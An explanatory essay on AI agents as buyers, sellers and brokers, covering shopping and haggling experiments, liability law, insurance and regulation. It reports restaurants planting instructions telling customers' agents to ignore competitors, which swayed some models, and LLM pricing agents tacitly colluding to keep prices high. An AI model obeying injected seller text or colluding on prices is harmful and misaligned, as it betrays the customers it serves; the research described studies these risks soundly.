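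The agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but the customer gets a worse deal if the best one comes a few seconds later. C.H. Robinson's 31-second quotes would be an even greater advantage in such a market, and brokers might start competing on speed, as stock traders have. A marketplace could prevent this by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together, much as Cramton and colleagues proposed for stock exchanges.

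Some of the restaurants cheated by using invented awards, fake reviews or instructions for the customer's agent to ignore their competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two small open models sometimes sent every payment to the cheating restaurant. But Sonnet 4.5 was among the worst at waiting for a second offer, so newer models were not better at everything. Unlike real businesses, the restaurants never changed their prices or learned from earlier sales.

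In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how AI agents choose products. They built a mock online shop that showed eight products, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick something suitable for a typical person, while shuffling the positions and randomly changing prices, ratings and labels.

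All three models chose products in the top row more often, but they favored different columns. For Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, being in the top row helped a product about as much as halving its price. A "sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chance of being chosen, while an "overall pick" label from the shop raised a 10% chance to between 20% and 43%. Agents like these would weaken Amazon's advertising business, but Amazon could still steer customers through its recommendations and page layout.

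The agents were also much less sensitive to price than one might expect. A 1% price rise cut a product's sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%, similar to how people respond to different brands. On Pricewatch, a site that listed memory modules by price, the same rise cut sales by 20% or more. Under the textbook rule, elasticities as low as the agents' would support profit margins of 45% to 60%. The comparison with Pricewatch is not entirely fair, because its customers were looking for a bargain and the agents had not been told to. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to prioritise price, they became considerably more price-sensitive but still favoured certain positions.

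Older models made basic mistakes. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time. Newer models made far fewer of these errors. But an update can also change which products an agent favours. A new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, switched from favouring products in the bottom row to those in the top row. A seller could therefore lose many customers overnight even if its product and its competitors stayed the same.

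Sellers can adapt too. In a further test, an AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the shopping agents. This had no significant effect in three quarters of cases, but in the others it raised the product's market share by as much as 24 percentage points. The shop had no separate product pages, and nobody tested what happens when all eight sellers rewrite their descriptions. The models in both shopping studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may no longer show some of these behaviors.

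### Haggling with a weaker agent

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) let agents bargain, which the agents in the mock shop could not do. Nine models negotiated over electronics, cars and property, with each model playing both buyer and seller. Both agents in a negotiation were told the retail price. The buyer's agent was also told its budget, and the seller's agent was told the wholesale cost. They could exchange messages for up to 30 rounds.

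The table compares average prices in 39 negotiations in which every pair of models reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the best negotiators and GPT-3.5 the worst.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,423,090 | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,452,699 | 2% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | $1,221,980 | 14% lower |

The averages are this high because property dominates the dollar figures. On a $400,000 home, a 2% difference would cost the buyer about $8,000. A human buyer's agent earns $9,680 at the usual rate, so a buyer who chose a cheap AI service that negotiated poorly could lose most of the savings on commission. Sellers had even more to lose, since those represented by three weaker models received 9.5% less on average than those represented by DeepSeek-R1.

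Buyers' agents also bargained less when they had more money to spend. The average discount was almost nine percentage points larger with the tightest budgets than with the largest. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Buyers might therefore do better by giving an agent a limit below their real one, at the risk of missing a good deal.

The smallest model in the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its budget in 12% of cases. The better models did so in about 1% to 3%, always when the budget was below the retail price. A payment limit outside the model could prevent this, much as a stockbroker's systems have to block orders that exceed a client's credit. The study's main weaknesses are that another AI model estimated the wholesale costs and that the results had no real consequences for anyone.

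Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to a real market. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend, let Claude sell some of their belongings and buy things from colleagues. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without asking anyone for approval. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard that went to someone who already had an identical one.

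Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. The average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

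Participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than the model. Those who told their agents to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic controlled for their higher asking prices.

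Retail investors who use only one broker are in a similar position. If customers can't judge their agents, suppliers have less reason to improve them and may compete on price or advertising instead. But the participants were volunteers at the company that makes the agents, trading mostly cheap things with people they would see again. Strangers selling houses or freight services would have more at stake and more reason to lie.

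### What happens when sellers respond

A customer with a good agent may save money at first, but sellers can change their prices. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car rental market to see how much of the saving would last. Six sellers, run by language models, charged around $70 a day, less than the $80 each rental cost them. They made up the difference with a refuelling charge of up to $15 and an optional extra of up to $12, which the customer had to cancel online before a deadline to avoid paying for it.

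Half of the 200 renters got an AI assistant that could cancel the extra. In a version of the market where sellers had to keep their old terms, the assistants saved their users $13.70 a day. In another version, where sellers could respond, they raised the daily rate by about $4.40 and the saving fell to $8.70. Sellers took back a little over a third of the original saving.

People without an assistant might have ended up spending more, because they faced the higher daily rate and still paid the fees. A simpler model with fixed rules predicted that they would spend $3.60 more a day. In 30 simulated markets, their spending rose by only 38 cents, with a margin of error of 94 cents. Sellers had also reduced their fees, which helped everyone. The estimate from the first ten markets was $1.71, but it fell to 38 cents after Huang and Xiao ran twenty more.

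The result depended on which AI model ran the sellers. When Huang and Xiao replaced only that model, the new sellers dropped their fees almost entirely. Sellers could also limit the assistants' help by accepting cancellations only by phone. Renters with an assistant cancelled the extra in time on 97% of rentals, but on only 13% when they had to cancel by phone. Amazon limits assistants more directly by blocking outside shopping agents.

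These renters behaved quite differently from people. They read the small print on 83% of days, whereas at most 1% of real shoppers open a software licence. One in six of those without an assistant failed to rent a car and had to spend $120 on taxis. Preventing this mistake accounted for $3.70 of the $8.70 that assistants saved. Real customers would be more likely to book the car and less likely to notice the fees. Huang and Xiao also cite a field experiment in which a shopping tool showed real customers the full price, including charges that sellers usually add later. The tool prevented most of the overpayment, but an experiment on individual shoppers can't show how sellers would respond if everyone had it.

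### Pricing software that keeps fees high

Sellers in the rental market had to compete harder when customers got assistants. But if sellers use AI to set their prices, they may stop competing without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion.

Suppose two brokers split 1,000 deals a day equally, charge $20 per deal and have a marginal cost of $2. Each earns $9,000 a day. If one cuts its fee to $19, it takes all the business and earns $17,000 a day, but its rival may respond by cutting its own fee to $2. If the response takes a day, the first broker gains an extra $8,000 once, then loses the $9,000 it used to earn each day. If the rival's software responds within a minute, the extra gain is only about $6. Fast repricing therefore removes most of the gain from undercutting a rival.

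With 18 brokers, each earns only $1,000 a day at the $20 fee. A broker that undercuts the others still earns $17,000 on the first day, and the extra $16,000 equals 16 days of profit at the $20 fee. A price war then has to last much longer to deter undercutting, so collusion is harder to maintain.

In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello found that fairly simple software could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. They used Q-learning programs, which try out prices and keep a running estimate of how profitable each one is in each situation. Nobody told the programs to cooperate and they could not communicate, but their profits usually ended up most of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and both then gradually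 returned to the high price. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so it was doubtful that real companies would let them run that long.

In work first posted in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told GPT-4 agents to earn as much as possible over the long run and had them set prices in competition with each other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that the three consider this the first experiment to test whether such agents raise prices without being told to collude. The agents did raise prices above the competitive level, and small changes to the wording of their instructions affected only how far above.

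In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well collusion survives when competitors differ, mainly using DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, and a "short-sighted" one optimised only for the present.

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
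| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| A large and a small model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |

The 36% for three sellers is odd because more competitors should make cooperation harder, but it nearly disappears with five. Differences in model size had almost no effect because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Additional tests with GPT-5-mini gave broadly similar results, and its agents also responded to instructions to avoid collusion.

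*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents a harder test, in which the products were identical and the cheapest seller got every customer, as in Bertrand's model. Most conventional learning programs eventually drove the price down close to cost. Language models competing with copies of themselves did the same when they were given only a summary of past results and chose a range of prices every 25 or 50 rounds. But models that were given the full history of their rival's prices and set a new price every round kept the price well above cost.

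When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two types, an agent of one type sometimes posted a high price while an agent of the other sold just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Both made a profit, and an auditor looking for identical prices would have missed the pattern. Checking the model and its instructions would not be enough either, because the outcome also depended on what data each agent received and how often it acted. Agents that set prices less often cost less to run, so brokers that handle cheap deals have a reason to choose this more competitive arrangement.

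Companies may also avoid competition by dividing up customers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products. The firms came to specialise in different products without communicating. Freight brokers' agents could in principle divide up routes in the same way.

The best-known real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations. According to Keppo and colleagues, research by Stephanie Assad and others found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. Tacit collusion is easier for petrol stations because they display their prices and have few neighbours. Freight brokers quote privately for loads that differ, and a shipper can call thousands of them. Tacit collusion seems more likely among a few companies that can see each other's prices, such as comparison websites or the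 suppliers of AI agents. It would also become easier if brokers shared their quotes through the same pricing service. The US Justice Department challenged this sort of data sharing in its case against the rental software company RealPage.

AI-Work seems to point the other way, since agents bid lower when the winning prices were published. The difference is probably due to the number of competitors. When many agents bid for each job, they mainly learn from past prices what they have to beat. When only two bid, each can also see whether the other has cut its price, and so when to respond.

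### When bids and enquiries cost almost nothing

Cheap agents can also raise costs by making too many requests, a problem economists call congestion. Suppose a homeowner's agent asks thirty plumbers to quote for the same repair, and each plumber spends 20 minutes on a reply. Together they spend ten hours, and only one gets the work. If every homeowner does this, a plumber has to charge enough for each job to cover about ten hours of unpaid quoting, or stop answering strangers.

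The same arithmetic explains why freight brokers can hardly avoid automating their quotes. A quote that takes a $30-an-hour employee 20 minutes costs the broker $10. If shippers' agents ask thirty brokers about every load, each broker spends an average of $300 on quotes for every load it wins, which is more than the $189.50 margin in FreightWaves' example. If automated quotes cost five cents each, it spends $1.50. A broker that quotes by hand would fail even if its customers liked its service as much as before.

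In hiring, people still have to judge the applications that software sends. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier, and that employers struggled to find serious candidates among them. A weak job market may explain part of the increase, but AI tools that write and submit applications have made it much easier for people to apply for jobs they are unlikely to get.

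Employers now receive more applications and find it harder to recognise the good ones. The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied this problem on Freelancer.com, where workers write a proposal for each project they bid on. Before AI writing tools, employers preferred workers whose proposals were clearly specific to the job, and those workers were more likely to finish it. A careful proposal took time, so it was a sign of ability and interest. Once AI could write one in seconds, employers could learn little from it. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if written proposals gave no information at all, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The estimate comes from a model fitted to one website, where coding projects are short and most clients never meet the worker.

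Help with writing does not always have this effect. In an earlier experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton found that those given software that corrected mistakes in the résumés they had written were 8% more likely to find work, and employers were no less satisfied with them. The software did not let jobseekers apply for jobs in bulk.

Marketplaces can limit congestion by charging for each bid. Upwork, a large freelance website, already makes workers spend paid credits to apply for most jobs. Even a small fee discourages an agent from bidding on everything, but the marketplace keeps the money, and newcomers who need many attempts to win their first job pay the most. Customers could instead ignore anyone they don't know, or pay somebody to pick out three bids worth reading, which is one of the jobs brokers have always done.

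## Who is liable when an AI broker makes a bad deal

Suppose a homeowner pays a small company $25 to find someone to build a kitchen. The company is two people and an AI agent that runs on a model rented from a large developer. The agent finds a kitchen maker on an online marketplace, negotiates a price and pays the full $50,000 in advance by bank transfer. The kitchen maker turns out to be a fake business advertised with stolen photographs, and the bank account that received the money is now empty.

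The thief owes the homeowner $50,000, but nobody can find the thief, so the loss falls on the homeowner, the company, the model supplier or the marketplace.

### Why the homeowner can't blame the software

In law, only a person or firm can be an agent. An AI agent doesn't qualify because it can't own money or be sued. The law treats it as a tool, so its actions count as those of whoever uses it.

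American states settled much of this question before modern AI existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) for states to adopt. The Act covers any program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a contract even if no person knew the terms, because the intention that contract law requires comes from people programming and using the machine. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the Act, and a federal law on electronic signatures also applies.

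The United Nations published a similar model law, which has no force until a country enacts it. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide by UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade law commission, lists factors that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the kitchen example, these factors point to the small company more than to the model supplier. The user may also be acting for someone else, and the guide leaves that relationship to ordinary agency law.

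The AI agent's actions count as the company's, and the company acts for the homeowner. If the agent had ordered the wrong size of kitchen from a genuine maker, the homeowner would probably have to honour the contract and then claim the cost from the company. But if the maker knew the company was exceeding its instructions, it could not hold the homeowner to the deal.

Someone who runs their own agent has no company between them and the seller. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as its user's tool, which helped Perplexity in its dispute with Amazon. If the assistant made a bad purchase, the same reasoning could leave the user to pay for it.

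Shoppers can also lose some legal protection by using an agent. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a person who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website can cancel if the site gave no chance to correct the mistake. The person must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. This right covers only mistakes by people, so if the shopper's AI agent enters 1,000, the shopper has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is usually harder to use.

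UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule that stops the other side from relying on a program's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. A kitchen maker could not hold a buyer to a $500,000 order for a $50,000 kitchen if the extra zero was obvious. But two programs may make a contract before any person can notice a mistake. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in 2020, after a fault on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange let a trading program sell at about 250 times the market price. The court asked what the program's author had known or expected when writing it, and upheld the trades.

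That approach is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer may have no particular deal in mind. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin questions whether a user who gives vague instructions intends the terms an AI system later chooses by its own judgement. The American Act leaves courts room to adapt to programs that learn from experience, which its drafters foresaw. For now, a user who wants to avoid unwelcome contracts would do better to set a spending limit than to rely on arguing that they didn't intend the terms.

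### What the company owes its customer

A human broker who acts for a customer usually owes a duty of care, which means working with the skill and care normal for brokers in that trade. This duty does not require the broker to guarantee the supplier. The company might owe nothing if the thief's forged documents would have fooled any careful broker, but the homeowner has a strong claim if checking the business register would have exposed the fraud.

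It is less clear whether courts will compare an AI broker with a competent person or with competent software. Software can check a register, an address and the origin of a photograph for a few cents, so skipping those checks is harder to excuse. A company would also have trouble showing that it chose its model carefully if published tests, such as the Magentic Marketplace experiment, had found that dishonest sellers could easily fool that model.

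The duty of loyalty requires a broker to put the customer's interests first. The broker must disclose conflicts of interest, and may not accept secret payments or act for both sides without the customer's consent. If the company had secretly taken $500 from a genuine kitchen maker for recommending it, the homeowner could claim that money even if the kitchen was perfect. The company can also break this duty by instructing its AI agent to favour suppliers that pay.

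Not every broker owes all of these duties. Some US states allow estate agents to help with a sale without owing full loyalty to either side, and in many states an insurance broker only has to obtain the cover the customer asked for. AI companies have a reason to describe themselves as software providers whose customers make their own decisions. They can also limit their liability by contract, perhaps to the $25 fee. European courts may strike out such a term as unfair under consumer law, while American courts are more willing to enforce it.

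### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

The best-known ruling concerns a much smaller sum. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused because its actual policy excluded applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with that policy.

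In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission." It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

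Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline carelessly gave him false information and he lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had made a binding promise. The homeowner could make a similar claim if the company's agent had described the kitchen maker as genuine. But other courts don't have to follow the decision, which came from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada also failed to submit the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a company that submits its terms might do better.

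The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result in January 2026. An AI app had given a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the court did not treat the promise as the provider's own, because AI is not a legal person and can't act as anyone's representative. The provider would be liable only if it had been at fault, for example by failing to warn users clearly. Neither side appealed.

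Under both rulings, software is not a legal person, but the cases involved different kinds of chatbot. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares, while nobody had set up the Chinese app to offer compensation. An AI broker is closer to Air Canada's chatbot, since a company uses it to make deals.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* reaches a similar conclusion through apparent authority, the rule that a principal must honour what its representative agrees to if the principal made the representative look authorised. A company's logo and an official customer service role could make software look authorised. On a strict view, software can't have authority because it isn't a legal agent, but a court can reach the same result by treating the software's messages as the company's own.

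Companies still try to take back offers made by their chatbots. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew one. Under ordinary contract law, a business can usually withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it. After that, it would need a reason such as an obvious mistake, and a generous price alone would not normally be enough.

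### Claims against the model supplier and the marketplace

The homeowner has no contract with the model supplier. The company does, but such contracts usually limit what the supplier has to pay. The homeowner could sue the supplier for negligence, but American and British courts usually don't let people recover a purely financial loss from a careless stranger. The main exception is when someone gives information to a particular person knowing that the person will rely on it. A supplier that provides a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses probably doesn't fit that exception.

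Courts have begun to hear other kinds of claims against AI developers. A Hamburg court held the operator of the Grok chatbot responsible for falsely stating that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). That case concerned a false public statement, whereas the homeowner lost money on a deal. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* discusses a case that could matter more to AI brokers, in which the insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over advice ChatGPT gave a woman about a legal dispute. If a developer can be liable for letting its model act as an unlicensed lawyer, other licensed trades might make the same argument.

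Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't use the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Some AI developers had tried this defence before the rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The California rule applies to both the small company and the model supplier, but gives the homeowner no new right to sue. Either defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. Blaming someone else may give the supplier only limited protection, because California generally lets a victim collect an entire financial loss from any defendant who shares the blame. If a court found the supplier 10% responsible and the company had no money, the supplier might have to pay all $50,000.

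The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, so a software maker can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it wasn't careless. Member states have to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026.

The homeowner could not use the directive to recover the $50,000. It covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. If a defective AI agent deleted the homeowner's family photographs, its maker might have to pay for recovering them. But money sent to a fake kitchen maker is pure financial loss, which doesn't result from any of those kinds of damage. Companies can't claim under the directive. National law on contracts and negligence still applies, but the Commission has withdrawn a separate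 proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases. The National Law Review (2026) reported in February that a bill in the US Senate would also apply product liability standards to AI tools.

The marketplace that listed the fake kitchen maker is also hard to sue. In the United States, a federal law protects websites from many claims over what other people post. EU rules require marketplaces to collect the identity and contact details of businesses that sell to consumers, which might have exposed the thief. Many marketplaces voluntarily refund fraud victims, but usually only if the payment went through their own system. If the marketplace had supplied the AI agent, it would owe whatever duties the small company owes in that role.

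### Why the riskiest broker can be the cheapest

The homeowner's best claim is usually against the company, but the company may have too few assets to pay it. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a judgment-proof firm has too little reason to be careful or to avoid risky business. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it would never have paid.

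Suppose two AI brokers each arrange 10,000 purchases a year, worth $50,000 each. Running the agent costs each broker $2 per purchase. The first broker spends another $18 per purchase checking the supplier, and one fake supplier a year gets through. The second skips the checks and books ten fake suppliers a year. The first can pay for its mistakes, but the second has only $100,000 and closes when that runs out.

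| For each purchase | Broker that checks | Broker that doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $2 | $2 |
| Checking suppliers | $18 | $0 |
| Losses the broker pays for | $5 | $10 |
| Lowest fee that covers its costs | $25 | $12 |
| Losses left with customers | $0 | $40 |
| Full cost | $25 | $52 |

The careless broker can charge less than half as much as the careful one, although its service costs twice as much once customers' losses are included. It causes $500,000 of losses a year and pays for a fifth of them. Checking suppliers would cost it $180,000 a year and protect only $100,000, so it has no financial reason to check. The checks would pay for themselves only if the owners had about $230,000 to lose, which is the cost of the checks plus the loss from the one fake supplier they would miss.

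AI makes this more likely because a firm can now arrange 10,000 purchases with few employees and little capital. Two people with $100,000 could once have handled perhaps a few hundred, so that money would have covered a much larger share of their mistakes.

Shavell's argument is strongest when the victims are strangers. A customer who knew that the careless broker carried an extra $40 of risk would choose the $25 broker. But the careless broker could have excellent reviews, because 999 out of 1,000 of its customers get what they paid for. The employees in Anthropic's office market could not tell a better agent from a worse one even after seeing their results.

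### Bonds and compulsory insurance

A bond gives victims a fund to claim from and gives the owners more to lose. The next table applies different rules to the same two brokers. It leaves out the cost of raising the money for a bond and the insurers' costs and profits.

| Rule | Lowest fee with checks | Lowest fee without checks |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | $25 | $12 |
| Bond of $75,000 | $25 | about $19.50 |
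| Bond of $1 million | $25 | $52 |
| Compulsory insurance, priced by risk | $25 | $52 |
| Compulsory insurance, one price for everyone | $47.50 | $29.50 |

With a $75,000 bond, the amount US freight brokers must post, the careless broker would still be cheaper. A $1 million bond would make it the more expensive of the two, but tying up that much money at 6% interest would cost $60,000 a year. That is $6 a purchase for a broker handling 10,000 purchases a year and $120 for a newcomer handling 500. A bond that grew with the value of a broker's deals would be easier on newcomers, though a regulator would have to track those deals.

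Compulsory insurance requires less capital, but its effect depends on whether the insurer can tell which brokers check their suppliers. If it can, it can charge $5 a purchase to brokers that check and $50 to those that don't. If it can't, and there are equally many of each, it has to charge everyone $27.50. A broker can then save $18 a purchase by dropping its checks, without paying more for insurance. As more brokers do this, the premium rises until everyone pays $50. Customers get their money back, but more of them deal with fake suppliers.

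Insurers need ways to test AI agents, and a few have started selling cover for AI failures. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays legal costs and damages when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a policyholder's agent normally booked one fake supplier in 1,000 purchases, a single mistake of that kind might not count as worse than expected. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits agents against its own standard and offers insurance based on the results.

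The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that three other insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Verisk's exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which mostly covers injuries and damaged property and would rarely cover losses from a deal with a fake kitchen maker even without the exclusions.

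A broker's professional liability insurance is more relevant, because it covers careless work. Many of these policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an AI agent's mistakes at no extra premium. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion that removes cover for almost any use of AI. Under that exclusion, a broker that let software make its deals could be paying for a policy that didn't cover most of its business.

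Insurers worry most that many agents will fail at once. When a human broker makes a mistake, brokers elsewhere don't usually make the same one that day. But if a model update makes 5,000 brokers' agents easier to deceive, and each agent loses $50,000 by booking a fake supplier, the losses total $250 million. An insurer could limit how many brokers it covers that rely on the same model, but only a few companies supply the best models.

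### Knowing who is behind an agent

All these remedies require someone to know which company runs an agent. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that a running AI system should carry an identifier linked to information such as its past incidents. For a broker's agent, the identifier could link to the company's name, licence and current insurance. A marketplace could then automatically reject uninsured agents, much as stock exchanges accept orders only through registered brokers.

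The agents would also have to follow common rules. Under the UNCITRAL model law, businesses can agree in advance on how to decide who an agent's message is attributed to, including through the rules of a platform they both use. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for automated deals between businesses, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft.

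An identifier doesn't provide money to cover losses, and thieves can steal it, as they do with trucking companies' registration numbers. A cryptographic signature is harder to copy than a number, but a thief can still register a new company under a false name. In the kitchen example, a check on the supplier would have helped the homeowner most. If kitchen makers had to leave a $50,000 deposit with the marketplace before taking payment in advance, the thief would have had nothing to gain, but many honest small firms could not have afforded to take part.

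## How regulators are responding

Regulators can set conditions before an AI agent makes its first deal, whereas the homeowner who lost $50,000 to a fake kitchen maker could sue only after the money was gone. Most regulators have so far preferred to apply laws written for human sellers and brokers. The table separates rules that already bind companies from advice and plans.

| Authority | Binding now | Guidance | Proposed or planned |
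|---|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Consumer and competition law | Advice on AI agents, March 2026 | |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | | Policy statement on manipulated AI systems, July 2026 |
| European Commission | Digital Markets Act, for the largest platforms | | Digital Fairness Act |
| China's planning, market and internet regulators | Rules on platform pricing, since April 2026 | | |

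### Britain and the launch of Muse

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the software. A British broker therefore could not escape a consumer protection case by blaming its model supplier. The guidance is not law, but the laws it explains allow fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

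The CMA gives the example of a service whose AI agent looks for the cheapest deal. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. Someone with suitable experience should also review the agent's answers regularly. If an employee on $30 an hour spends five minutes reviewing one conversation in every hundred, this adds only 2.5 cents to the average cost of a conversation.

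The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) considers future risks. An agent may not be a "faithful servant", and it may steer users in ways that are hard to notice when each user gets different advice. Users may also find it difficult to switch agents if they can't take the record of their preferences with them. A new agent that negotiates better could then lose to one that already has the customer's preferences on record. The CMA suggests portable data, secure digital identities and common technical standards, but it has not made them compulsory for AI agents and does not want "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation".

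The launch of Meta's Muse was an early test of this approach. On October 30, the four regulators that coordinate through the DRCF, which are responsible for competition, finance, data protection and communications, set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). In a joint letter to ministers on November 16, they explained what they expected of companies launching such products (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

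Muse launched in Britain on November 24. That day the CMA (2026) announced that, after several weeks of discussions, Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. It did not say which terms had changed. It also advised people to check an agent's permissions and consider starting with limited use. This leaves some of the checking to customers, although the CMA points out that suppliers will always know far more about the risks. The financial regulator's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

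Existing law applies immediately, but it may not settle every case. In April the same forum had warned that autonomous systems were making liability, consent and user control less clear, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Companies told the forum they wanted rules tied to how much an agent can do on its own.

### The FTC's reluctance to write rules

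The FTC has taken a similar position but has given less guidance. Its consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, said in early 2026 that the agency had "no appetite for anything AI-related" when asked about new rules (Holland & Knight, 2026). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that it was too early for new laws, but that companies are responsible for what their agents do. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan concludes from Ferguson's remarks about audit trails that companies will need to record who authorised each task and what limits they set.

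Without a specific rule, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act unless the company violates certain statutes or an earlier order. It can order an AI broker to stop steering customers, but the broker may keep much of what it earned before the order.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed to treat some manipulation of AI systems as deception if it goes against what consumers reasonably expect. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that the ordinary legal test would apply, under which a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. An agent that promised the best hotel but secretly ranked hotels by commission would seem to meet that test.

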